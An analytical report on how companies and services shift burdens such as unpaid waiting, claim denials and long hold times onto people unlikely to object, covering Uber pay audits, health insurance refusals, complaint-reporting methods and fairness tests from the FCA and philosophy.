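The fieldwork is good evidence that pay varies and that drivers struggle to predict it. It is weaker evidence of why, because Dubal had no access to the software and inferred much of the personalization from what companies do with consumer prices. Uber rejects the inference, and in a 2021 letter quoted in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* it called suggestions that it varied prices by profiling users "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". Dubal replies that outsiders have no way to check.

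Two later pieces of evidence bear on the dispute. WFDD (2023), an American public radio station, reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room. The app offered one of them slightly more for nearly identical jobs. This comes close to a paired test, in which two cases differ in a single feature, but the brothers' driving records could have differed in many ways, and they could only guess at the reason. Then, on a call with investors in early 2024, Uber's chief executive described "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences" or on patterns in their behaviour. He said that Uber would now focus on offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver. His description is hard to reconcile with a system that ignores who the driver is, but it does not prove that the 2021 denial was false when Uber made it, or that the company lowers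 pay for drivers who accept readily.

Many workers may not suspect that others are paid differently for the same work. In *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*, De Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) showed five false statements about gig work to 236 online workers who do small tasks on a website. One statement was that any two people who put the same labour and hours into the same task earn the same. Of the workers, 227 believed at least one statement. Drivers who trade screenshots with one another are probably better informed, but anyone who believes that everybody gets the same rate has no reason to complain about unequal pay.

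### Auditing Uber with its drivers' data

The chief executive's words come from *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an audit of more than 1.5 million trips made by 258 Uber drivers in the UK between 2016 and 2024.

The data came from Uber through subject access requests, which anyone in the UK and the EU can use to require an organization to hand over the personal data it holds about them. Drivers authorized Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to make the requests for them. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. The University of Oxford researchers removed names and other identifying details, and held a session with 15 drivers to help decide what to measure.

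An access request gives auditors the company's own records, which are more complete than screenshots from volunteers, but the process is slow. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers to get a reply. The files had no common trip number, so Binns and colleagues matched fares to payments by timestamp. In February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare appeared to change meaning, which left a one-year gap in the figures for Uber's share.

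The audit compares the periods before and after dynamic pricing, which Uber introduced in London in February 2023 and across the UK by that summer. Before then, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber took a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

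### Hourly pay and unpaid waiting

How much a driver earns per hour depends on which hours count. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available for a trip. Uber counts and pays for only the time they spend driving to passengers and carrying them.

| Hours counted | Average pay per hour, 2020–2024 | Year before dynamic pricing* | Year after* |
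|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work (tribunal) | £15.98 | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driving to pick-up and on trip (Uber) | £29.46 | £37.01 | £35.91 |

*\*Adjusted for inflation, so not directly comparable with the first column.*

Drivers still had to pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of these amounts.

Pay fell by about 3% on Uber's definition but by 14% on the tribunal's. Dividing pay on the tribunal's definition by pay on Uber's suggests that drivers were on a trip or heading to one for roughly 60% of their time on the app in the year before dynamic pricing, and roughly 53% in the year after. Most of the 14% fall came from additional waiting, which Uber's definition leaves out. In most months from 2023 onwards, drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

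Drivers at the session understood that an extra driver on standby costs Uber very little. One pointed out that the company could put everyone on the road at once at no cost to itself, however little work there was. Passengers get a car faster, while drivers give up their time and pay for the fuel.

### An average that stayed put

Responding to reports that it kept as much as 47% of some fares, Uber said that its share was not that high when averaged over a week and had been stable for many years. The audit partly supports this. Uber's mean share was still 25% after dynamic pricing, but the median rose from 25% to 29%, and only 46% of drivers kept an average of at least 75% of the fare.

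The mean can hold steady while the median rises because on some trips Uber pays the driver more than the passenger paid. Suppose there are five trips:

| Passenger's fare | Uber's share | Uber keeps |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | −7% | −£0.56 |
| £10 | 25% | £2.50 |
| £12 | 29% | £3.48 |
| £20 | 33% | £6.60 |
| £30 | 45% | £13.50 |

The mean share is 25% and the median is 29%, but Uber keeps £25.52 of the £80 that passengers paid, or 32%, because it takes the largest shares from the most expensive trips. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Uber took a larger share of higher fares, and drivers earned less per minute on the trips that cost passengers most. After paying the driver, Uber had £11.70 left from each hour on a trip between March 2023 and October 2024, up 38% from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022. Not all of this was profit, because Uber had other costs to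 cover.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Uber now gives drivers weekly averages of its share, which exclude passenger discounts and fees such as London's congestion charge. The audit did not deduct these. An auditor who receives only a company's average share should also ask for the median and the share of total fares, and calculate all three using the same definition.

### Which drivers lost

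Binns and colleagues had monthly data for 114 of the drivers for both the year before and the year after dynamic pricing began. These drivers' average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Ninety-three earned less per hour than before and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before dynamic pricing, but a gap then opened between them and partly closed towards the end of 2024.

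The audit found that drivers whose hourly pay held steady or rose tended to accept more of the offers they received than drivers whose pay fell, though the difference was not large. If the platform simply paid less to people who put up with more, the drivers with the highest acceptance rates should have lost the most. The two groups did not clearly differ in hours or years of experience.

This is evidence against a simple account in which Uber punishes compliance, but it is consistent with several others. A driver who takes every job may spend less time waiting, and so earn more per hour even if each offer is lower. Some drivers at the session suspected that the system sent them fewer jobs after a refusal. Better offers may also lead drivers to accept more jobs, since they have less reason to turn them down. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need data on declined offers as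 well as completed trips, and would compare what the platform offered drivers with different acceptance records for near-identical trips.

In the same audit, Binns and colleagues trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, such as its distance, duration and time of day. They scored each model by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. One trained on 2022 data scored −54 on trips from 2023, so what drivers had learned about which jobs paid well was suddenly of little use. But a model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on trips from 2024, so pay under the new system followed a pattern, and features of the trip accounted for most of the variation. This leaves less room for personalized pay than some drivers suspect, but it does not rule it out.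 Trips differ so much in length that cutting one driver's pay by 5% would hardly change the score, and the test does not cover which drivers were offered which trips.

The 258 drivers are a small part of a British workforce of about 100,000, and they volunteered, perhaps because they already had grievances. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed during these years, and drivers at the session blamed some of the waiting on a wave of new recruits. Binns and colleagues say their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. However, a fixed commission could not have produced the wide spread in Uber's share.

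### Shifts at short notice

Shop workers get an hourly wage, but an employer can still shift the cost of uncertain demand onto them by deciding late who works when. The clearest example is the on-call shift, where an employee must keep the time free and learns only hours beforehand whether to come in. Suppose someone keeps 20 hours free in a week, works 12 of them at $15 an hour and gets nothing for the rest. The payslip shows $15 an hour, but the $180 they earn comes to $9 for each hour they kept free. The two definitions of a driver's working time differ in the same way.

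Retailers have long argued that late schedule changes are unavoidable because customers are unpredictable. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert, Kesavan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the clothing chain Gap. The experiment covered 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas and ran for 35 weeks from November 2015. All 28 stopped using on-call shifts and published schedules two weeks ahead. In 19 stores, which the researchers chose at random, managers also gave employees more consistent start and finish times and promised a core group at least 20 hours a week, though this was not a firm guarantee. Employees could swap shifts through an app, and some stores received extra staff at busy times.

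Compared with the other nine stores, median sales in the 19 rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. In *Doing Well by Doing Good*, Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) later estimated that sales rose by 3.3% and productivity, again, by about 5%. Much of the instability came from Gap's headquarters, which changed promotions late, gave stores inaccurate information about deliveries and sent executives on visits that managers had to prepare for.

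So unstable schedules were not saving the company money overall in those stores. A system that scores managers on weekly labour costs would not show this, because the wages saved by cancelling a shift appear at once and the sales lost to inexperienced or tired staff do not. The experiment could not measure the effects of two weeks' notice or of ending on-call shifts, since every store had both. It also could not separate the effects of the remaining changes, because the 19 stores adopted them as a package.

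Scheduling software can also penalize workers for refusing work. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo had unlawfully penalized its riders by reducing their access to future shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A rule like this first penalizes the people who object, which gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet.

To find out whether short-notice changes fall mainly on people who rarely object, an auditor could count the hours an employer added, moved or cancelled for each employee after publishing each schedule. The auditor could then compare the totals for people who have the same job and stated availability but differ in how often they have turned down a change.

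### Unpaid work for loyal employees

Managers without software may also pick out tolerant people. *Loyal workers are selectively and ironically targeted for exploitation* (Stanley, Neck and Neck, 2023) reports experiments with nearly 1,400 managers recruited online. The managers read about John, a fictional 29-year-old whose company was short of money, and said how willing they would be to give him extra hours and duties without extra pay.

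Managers were more willing to ask John for unpaid work when the description called him loyal than when it called him disloyal. In another version, they read a letter of recommendation that praised him for loyalty, honesty or fairness. They were more willing to ask for unpaid work after reading the letter about loyalty than after reading either of the others, so a generally good reputation does not explain the result. The managers assumed a loyal person would be willing to make sacrifices for the company.

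Stanley, Neck and Neck also tested the reverse and found that managers rated John as more loyal when he had a record of agreeing to extra work than when he had a record of refusing it. The two effects could reinforce each other, because an employee who agrees once looks more loyal and so becomes the obvious person to ask next time. A pay model trained on past acceptances could create the same loop.

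The managers were responding to a story, and a manager who works with John every day may behave differently. The experiments also do not show how much unpaid work loyal employees do. But the results fit badly with Hirschman's expectation that loyal members will speak up, because these managers took loyalty as a sign that John would accept unpaid work.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) is the EU's main attempt to regulate this kind of management. It requires member states to write its rules into national law by 2 December 2026. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

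Under the directive, the law presumes that a person is an employee if the platform controls their work, and the company has to prove otherwise. The other main rules concern automated management:

- **Information.** Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and judge them. They must also explain significant decisions, such as suspending an account.
- **Human decisions.** Qualified staff must monitor the systems, and only a person can decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can ask for a human to review a significant decision and can contest it.
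- **Limits on data.** Mondaq's *New EU directive impacting digital platforms and individuals working for them* lists data that platforms may not process, including data on a worker's emotional or psychological state and private conversations. Platforms also may not collect personal data while someone is neither working nor offering to work.
- **Collective rights.** Platforms must assess the risks to workers' data with the involvement of workers' representatives, and consult those representatives before changing their systems. They must also give workers a private channel for talking to one another.

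The prohibited data do not include records of which offers a worker has accepted, so a platform could still use acceptances to set pay if it meets the duties to inform and explain. Dubal would ban personalized pay outright and would not let workers waive the protection.

Employee status would help with unpaid waiting where national law counts waiting as working time, but it would do less about pay differences above the minimum wage. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* makes this argument about the United States, where the minimum wage is low and the law makes exceptions for waiting time. It concludes that Uber and Lyft could employ their drivers and still use personalized pay to steer them.

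Another weakness of the right to contest a decision is that it helps only those who use it. The duties to inform workers and consult their representatives apply even if no worker comes forward, so they should matter more to a driver who never complains.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put these rights into law by the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Only four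 EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports union warnings that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

Regulators can sometimes act without the directive. In August 2026, Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

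## Measuring shifted costs in waiting times and refusals

When an insurer raises a price or a platform lowers pay, the burden is money, which an auditor can compare between people. Triage means deciding whom to serve first, whom to serve later and whom to turn away, so its burdens are longer waits and lost entitlements. These are harder to measure because many organizations start counting only when someone makes a request, and a patient who accepts a wrongful refusal looks the same in the insurer's files as one who was correctly refused.

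### Denied health insurance claims

American health insurers can reject a bill after treatment or refuse prior authorization, the approval that many plans require before treatment starts. They save money if the refusal stands. Patients can appeal to the insurer and then, in some cases, to an outside reviewer.

KFF, a non-profit that researches health policy, publishes figures on how often insurers refuse to pay bills and how often they refuse to approve care in advance. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills sent to insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal website where people buy their own health insurance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older and disabled Americans.

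| 2024 | HealthCare.gov plans (after treatment) | Medicare Advantage (before treatment) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85 million in-network claims, 19% of the total | 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total |
| Share that patients or doctors appealed | under 1% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals where the insurer changed its decision | about 34% | 80.7% |

Some unappealed refusals do the patient no harm, such as the rejection of a duplicate bill. On HealthCare.gov, 25% of the reasons insurers gave for refusals were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and only 5% were that the treatment was not medically necessary. But many patients also don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 34% of people with marketplace plans knew they had a right to an outside review, compared with 58% of people on Medicare.

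Insurers reverse four in five of the refusals that people appeal, but they might not reverse as many of the rest, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some reversals may also not indicate a mistake, since KFF points out that an appeal may succeed because the original request lacked a document. Applying the four-in-five rate to all Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 would give about 3.3 million mistaken refusals, which may therefore be too high.

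A random sample of refusals avoids the first problem. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services drew one from a single week in June 2019 and had experts review the cases, whether or not anyone had appealed. Its 2022 report found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share applied in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests. This estimate is a sixth of the one based on appeals, but it still exceeds the total number of appeals that year, about 470,000.

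Comparisons between insurers also depend on whether the auditor counts refusals per request or per member. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests, the highest share among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, while Humana refused 5.8% and Elevance 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received only 1.0 request per member, against 2.2 for Humana and 3.0 for Elevance. Multiplying the two figures gives about 13 refusals per 100 members at all three companies. UnitedHealth may require approval less often and mainly for doubtful treatments, which would raise its refusal rate without making it any stricter.

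These data cannot show whether insurers refuse more often when a patient is unlikely to appeal, because Medicare Advantage insurers report totals for each contract without breaking them down by treatment or type of plan. Medicare's administrators began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detail and expect to extend it to all plans in 2027.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth has used it since 2019 for stays in skilled nursing facilities. Patients and the estates of patients sued the company in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the program in place of medical professionals and knew that it had a 90% error rate. It also alleges that the company carried on because it knew that only "roughly 0.2%" of policyholders would appeal.

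According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, the 90% is the share of challenged refusals that were later reversed, so it has the same weakness as the 80.7% above. The 0.2% matches a KFF figure that Healthcare Dive cited in its report on the lawsuit. But KFF calculated that figure, in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, for HealthCare.gov customers, who have a different kind of insurance from the plaintiffs.

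Insurers still have an incentive to refuse after this correction. An insurer would reverse about 2 of every 1,000 refusals using the complaint's figures, and about 93, at least in part, using the Medicare Advantage figures for 2024. Even with the higher figure, the other 907 refusals would stand.

Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, also describes a target first reported by the health news site STAT. In 2023, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran the program, told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and employees who missed the target risked discipline. Such a target is a proxy objective that penalizes employees whose patients recover slowly. If employees made exceptions mainly for families who objected, other slow-recovering patients would lose care they needed, even though the program had no information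 about who was likely to object.

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth relied on a low overall appeal rate, but not that the company picked out patients who would keep quiet. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms that appeals were submitted on his behalf, so he was not one of the quiet patients. Potter writes that the family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

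UnitedHealth denies both the alleged error rate and the allegation about appeals. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's Hospital Review that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary and that nH Predict is a tool to help plan a patient's recovery (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In court, the company has called the claim that the program makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise."

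Most of the original claims are no longer in the case. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaced several of them, but he let claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A win for the plaintiffs would prove that the company broke this promise, but not that it exploited patients' reluctance to appeal.

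The documents UnitedHealth must produce may be more informative than the verdict. In March 2026, an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) required the company to hand over material on how nH Predict works, the savings it expected on care after a hospital stay, and how it rewarded the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the program's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may be unable to rerun it on past patients. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company started using naviHealth and the program. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it does not establish that the refusals were wrong or that the program caused them.

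In September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add the defence that the plaintiffs, who say they overpaid for their insurance, cannot challenge premiums the company filed with regulators. The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). As of that month, it had not certified the case as a class action or decided how UnitedHealth used the program.

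### Using duplicate reports to measure silence

An auditor can have doctors review a sample of refusals because each refusal leaves a file, but a fallen tree that nobody reports leaves no record to sample. The study of heating complaints in New York dealt with this problem by using building records to predict which boilers would fail. *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing* (2024), by Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg, presents a method that doesn't need such predictions.

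A district with 200 reported trees may have had 210 fallen trees or 500. But once one person has reported a tree, the city knows that it exists, and any further reports of the same tree reveal how readily local people report. The method has five steps:

1. Group all the reports that concern the same incident.
2. For each incident, start a clock at the first report and stop it when the city inspects or deals with the problem, or after a fixed maximum time.
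3. Count the further reports that arrive while the clock is running. Leave out the first one.
4. Add up the further reports in a district and divide by the total time on its clocks. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, this gives the reporting rate, written *λ*.
5. Calculate the average delay between an incident and its first report, which is 1/*λ*.

Suppose a crew reaches every reported tree ten days after the first report, in both of these districts:

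| | District X | District Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trees | 200 | 200 |
| Total days on the clocks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Further reports | 400 | 100 |
| Reporting rate per tree per day (*λ*) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average delay before the first report | 5 days | 20 days |
| Average time from fall to crew's arrival | 15 days | 30 days |

The city's records would show a ten-day response in both districts, although a tree in Y lies in the road twice as long.

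Leaving out the first report matters because every incident in the data has one, even in neighbourhoods where people rarely report problems. If the auditor counted it, the rates would be 0.3 and 0.15, and a fourfold difference in reporting would look twofold.

The same rates can be used to estimate how many fallen trees are never reported. Suppose each tree disappears after ten days if nobody reports it, perhaps because a neighbour saws it up. The chance that no report arrives in *D* days is *e*^(−*λD*), which is about 14% in X and 61% in Y. If X and Y each had 200 reported trees, X must have had about 231 fallen trees and Y about 508.

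Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 in Chicago. Their regression let the reporting rate vary with both the incident and the neighbourhood, so they could compare similar problems in different places. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported similar incidents three times as fast as residents of others. In New York, residents reported faster in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer and whiter, and where more people had degrees.

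The calculation assumes that people are as likely to report a problem after the first report as before it. If neighbours tell one another that someone has already called, there will be fewer duplicates and the method will overestimate the delay. This could make residents of a close-knit street seem slower to report problems than they are. Repeated calls from one person have the opposite effect, so it makes sense to count each person only once per incident. The method also relies on city staff recognizing duplicates equally well in every district.

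A low reporting rate is not quite the same as slack. A fallen tree on an empty road may go unreported because few people pass it, while one on a busy road may go unreported because residents no longer expect the city to respond. Anyone who needs the road faces the same delay in both cases. More inspections would help in the first case, but in the second the city might also have to regain some of the residents' trust.

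### Airlines answering complaints on Twitter

For *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (2018), Priyanga Gunarathne, Huaxia Rui and Abraham Seidmann analysed more than three million messages that customers sent to seven major US airlines on Twitter, now X. They found that the airlines paid significantly more attention to users with more followers. An airline that wants to protect its reputation has a reason to do this, because a complaint to 50,000 followers can do more damage than the same complaint to 50.

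*Whose and What Social Media Complaints Have Happier Resolutions?* (2017), an earlier study of one American airline by the same researchers, looked at how customers felt at the end of an exchange. Those with more influence online were more likely to end up satisfied. Customers who had complained to the airline on social media before were less likely to feel better.

Customers with few followers did complain, so they are not strictly quiet parties, but they lack the power to harm the airline by complaining. An airline that measured only how likely customers are to complain would miss them.

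The studies don't prove that follower counts caused the difference. People with large audiences may write clearer messages, fly more often or describe problems that are easier to solve. Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of what the airline did, because two passengers can feel differently about the same voucher. An auditor could test the effect more directly by sending an airline the same complaint from two accounts that differ only in their number of followers and comparing the replies.

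Race may matter too. In *Racial Bias in Customer Service* (2022), Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann found that U.S. airlines were less likely to answer complaints from customers whose profile pictures showed they were Black. An auditor who compared only large and small accounts could miss this difference.

### Customer-value scores and hold times

A company can rank callers before anyone has heard what is wrong. Diane Brady described an early version in the *BusinessWeek* article *Why Service Stinks* (2000). When a customer called the American bank First Union about a credit card, the employee saw a coloured square on the screen. Green meant a profitable customer who should get favours such as waived fees, and red meant one who lost the bank money. Khadeeja Safdar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *On Hold for 45 Minutes? It Might Be Your Secret Customer Score* (2018) that companies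 were using estimates of customer lifetime value to decide how long callers waited.

These articles are good evidence that companies rank callers, but they do not measure how many minutes a low score adds to a caller's wait. Queueing theory can suggest how large the effect might be. Suppose one employee answers calls that last five minutes on average and is busy 80% of the time. If calls arrive at random, vary widely in length and nobody hangs up, callers wait 20 minutes on average when the employee takes them in order. If half the callers have a high score and are answered before the rest, the overall average is still 20 minutes, but high-scoring callers wait under 7 minutes on average and the others wait over 33.

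Loyal customers may be worth a lot, so a value score does not necessarily penalize them. That depends on whether the company also estimates who will leave. When all calls take about equally long, a company minimizes its total losses by first answering the caller whose waiting costs it the most per minute. That cost is the future profit from the caller multiplied by the chance that another minute on hold drives them away.

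| Caller | Expected future profit | Chance of leaving per extra minute | Expected loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer comparing offers | £2,000 | 0.1% | £2.00 |
| Customer of twenty years | £3,000 | 0.02% | £0.60 |
| Customer who rarely buys | £100 | 0.3% | £0.30 |

A queue that ranks customers by value alone serves the customer of twenty years first. If it ranks them by expected loss, which also accounts for how likely each customer is to leave, that customer's loyalty puts them behind the new one. The customer who rarely buys comes last under both rankings, despite being the most likely to leave.

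To find out which rule a company uses, an auditor needs its call records with each caller's score, reason for calling and time on hold. The auditor should compare people who called about the same problem at about the same time of day. Callers who hung up should be included too, because an average based only on answered calls leaves out some of the longest waits. If the company gives the scores to an AI agent that handles refunds, the auditor should compare refusals in the same way.

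### Equal need, not equal complaint

In all of these cases, the auditor should compare outcomes between people with equal need, never between people who complained equally. Need means whatever the service is supposed to respond to, such as whether a patient meets the coverage rules or how dangerous a fallen tree is.

Comparing only the people who complained can even reverse the result. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 requests from a quiet group, 40 of them wrongly, and 100 from a vocal group, 20 of them wrongly. The quiet group appeals only the 5 most obvious mistakes and wins every appeal. The vocal group appeals 40 refusals, including all 20 mistakes, and wins 20. An auditor who looks only at appeals will find four times as many proven mistakes against the vocal group, and might also conclude that the insurer treats the quiet group better, since it grants all of their appeals and only half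 of the vocal group's. But 35 people in the quiet group are still wrongly denied care, compared with none in the vocal group.

A good counterargument is that people often complain because their need is greater. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg found that residents reported more serious incidents faster. In hospitals, a relative may notice that a patient is getting worse before the staff do. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after doctors failed to act on her parents' concerns about her worsening condition. England's health service has since introduced Martha's Rule, which lets patients and families ask for an urgent review by a different team. A hospital that ignored such requests in order to treat quiet and vocal families alike would endanger patients.

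How much a complaint reveals depends on how readily the person complains. Suppose 10% of the flats in a city have a dangerous heating fault. In one district, 60% of tenants with a fault call the city, and so do 15% of tenants without one. In a second district, both rates are half as high.

| | More vocal district | Quieter district |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous fault if the tenant calls | 31% | 31% |
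| Chance of a dangerous fault if the tenant does not call | 5.0% | 7.8% |

Inspectors should visit the tenants who called first, giving calls from both districts the same priority. They should then visit the other flats in the district where tenants are less likely to complain, because silence there is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If tenants in that district called only about the worst faults, their calls would deserve more weight than calls from the other district. A service can therefore use complaints as evidence of need, as long as it adjusts for how readily people complain and looks for other evidence about those who don't.

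An auditor can check whether a service responds to urgency or to the number of complaints by comparing waits for problems that inspectors found equally serious but that drew different numbers of complaints. If complaints only conveyed urgency, these waits should differ little. Any remaining difference may be a reward for complaining, although it may also reflect details that callers gave inspectors and nobody recorded. Delays can also distort the comparison, because a leak that waits three weeks for an inspector will look worse than it did on the first day. To find problems nobody reported, the city would have to send inspectors to a random sample of addresses.

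## Deciding whether an unequal burden is unfair

An audit can show that one group pays more or waits longer than another with the same need, but not whether the difference is unfair. Few people object, for example, when cinemas charge students less than other adults for the same seat.

The FCA needed a way to tell acceptable price differences from unacceptable ones before it could decide what to do about price walking. Its staff proposed six questions in a research note (Starks, Reynolds and colleagues, *Price discrimination in financial services*, 2018). The note defines price discrimination as charging different prices to customers who cost the same to serve but differ in what they are willing to pay. It separates procedural fairness, which concerns how a firm treats its customers, from distributive fairness, which concerns whether some should pay more than others. The FCA consulted on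 the questions in October 2018, and *Fair Pricing in Financial Services* (2019) explains how it would use them.

| Question | Lesser concern | Greater concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Wealthier people, such as those with more money than time | People who may be vulnerable, for example because of low income or old age |
| How much? | Small differences in profit that hardly affect those paying more | Large differences that significantly harm them |
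| How many people? | A very small minority | A significant group |
| How does the firm discriminate? | Openly, by behaviour that people can easily change | Secretly, by characteristics that people cannot easily change |
| Is the product essential? | No, though some people want it | Yes, like a current account or motor insurance |
| How would society see it? | Little concern | Persistent and widespread concern |

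The FCA can let a severe answer to one question outweigh mild answers to the rest, and it does not add the answers up into a score. For example, it capped rent-to-own prices even though the market was small, because the customers were vulnerable and each stood to lose a lot. After judging fairness, the FCA considers wider effects, such as those on competition, before deciding whether to act. It may leave an unfair practice alone if stopping it would do more harm. An auditor can ask the same questions about a queue or a rota by measuring the harm in hours instead of pounds.

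### The questions applied to home insurance

In home insurance, the people harmed were mostly customers who did not switch or negotiate, and they tended to know less about how insurers set prices. In the FCA's survey, 12% of home customers had renewed automatically without doing any research, compared with 23% of those least able to absorb a financial shock. About 4 million home customers paid high or very high prices in 2018. They would have saved £750 million, or nearly £190 each, if their premiums had carried average margins.

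Insurers set these prices with complex models and did not tell customers that staying with the same insurer would cost them more. Mortgage lenders usually require buildings insurance, so many customers could not go without it. Five of the six answers therefore give more reason for concern, at least for buildings cover.

The answer to the question about society is less clear. In the same survey, 87% of home customers thought it unfair for someone who had stayed five years to pay more than a comparable new customer. But about 80% thought it fair that people who shop around save money. If the same people answered both questions, at least 67% gave both answers, even though a saving for people who shop around means a higher price for those who don't. Only 53% thought the higher price unfair for a customer described as too busy to shop around, perhaps because of a new baby.

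Wording had a similar effect in the telephone surveys of Canadians reported in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986). When a popular car was scarce, 71% thought it unfair for a dealer to charge $200 above the list price, but only 42% thought it unfair to withdraw a $200 discount. An insurer can likewise describe a renewal increase as the end of an introductory offer. Public opinion is a reason to look closely at a practice, but it is too sensitive to wording to determine whether the practice is unfair, and the FCA does not treat it as decisive.

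### The argument premise by premise

The six questions help to judge how serious an unequal burden is. They do not spell out what makes it wrong. The case against price walking, or against the service that makes its patient customers wait, goes like this:

1. One person bears a greater burden than another who has the same need and costs the same to serve.
2. The burden falls on that person because they are unlikely to object.
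3. Whoever runs the system could not justify that reason to them.
4. So it is wrong to make them bear the extra burden.

The conclusion relies on the principle, not stated in the list, that anyone who imposes an extra burden on a person owes them a reason they could accept.

### What counts as a fair price

Equal need and equal cost are not enough to identify a fair price. In the earlier insurance example, two customers each cost £300 to cover, but one paid £330 and the other £400. The insurer could remove the inequality by charging both £400, which would help neither customer.

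The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. In Alan Wertheimer's influential account, the fair price is the one that buyers and sellers would reach in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. The market has to be hypothetical because price walking was normal in the real one. In the hypothetical market, insurers would bid both prices down to about £300, so the first customer overpays by £30 and the second by £100.

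The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Wertheimer counts too many prices as unfair. People may fairly charge for what they know, as universities do, and it is not unfair to have to buy a sandwich because you left your lunch at home. Whether ignorance or pressure makes a price unfair seems to depend on how severe the ignorance or pressure is and what caused it.

Other accounts also have problems. One account holds that a fair deal splits the gains equally. But if a hiker dying of thirst pays $1,000 for a bottle of water and values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gain, and this account implies that she is exploiting the seller. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder hold that we exploit people when we profit from them without ensuring that their basic needs are met. This leaves out a rich man tricked into selling his yacht too cheaply. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation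 requires an earlier injustice, so an insurer would not exploit someone who simply finds comparing quotes dull. Robert Goodin thinks the source of a person's vulnerability makes no difference to whether they are exploited.

Under most of these accounts, it is unfair for an insurer to charge a poor customer double for cover she must have while keeping her uninformed. The accounts differ mainly on whether it is unfair to overcharge comfortable customers who don't bother to switch. An auditor who finds that most of the overcharged customers are in this second group should expect reasonable people to disagree about whether the pricing is unfair, and should report who the customers are as well as how much they lost.

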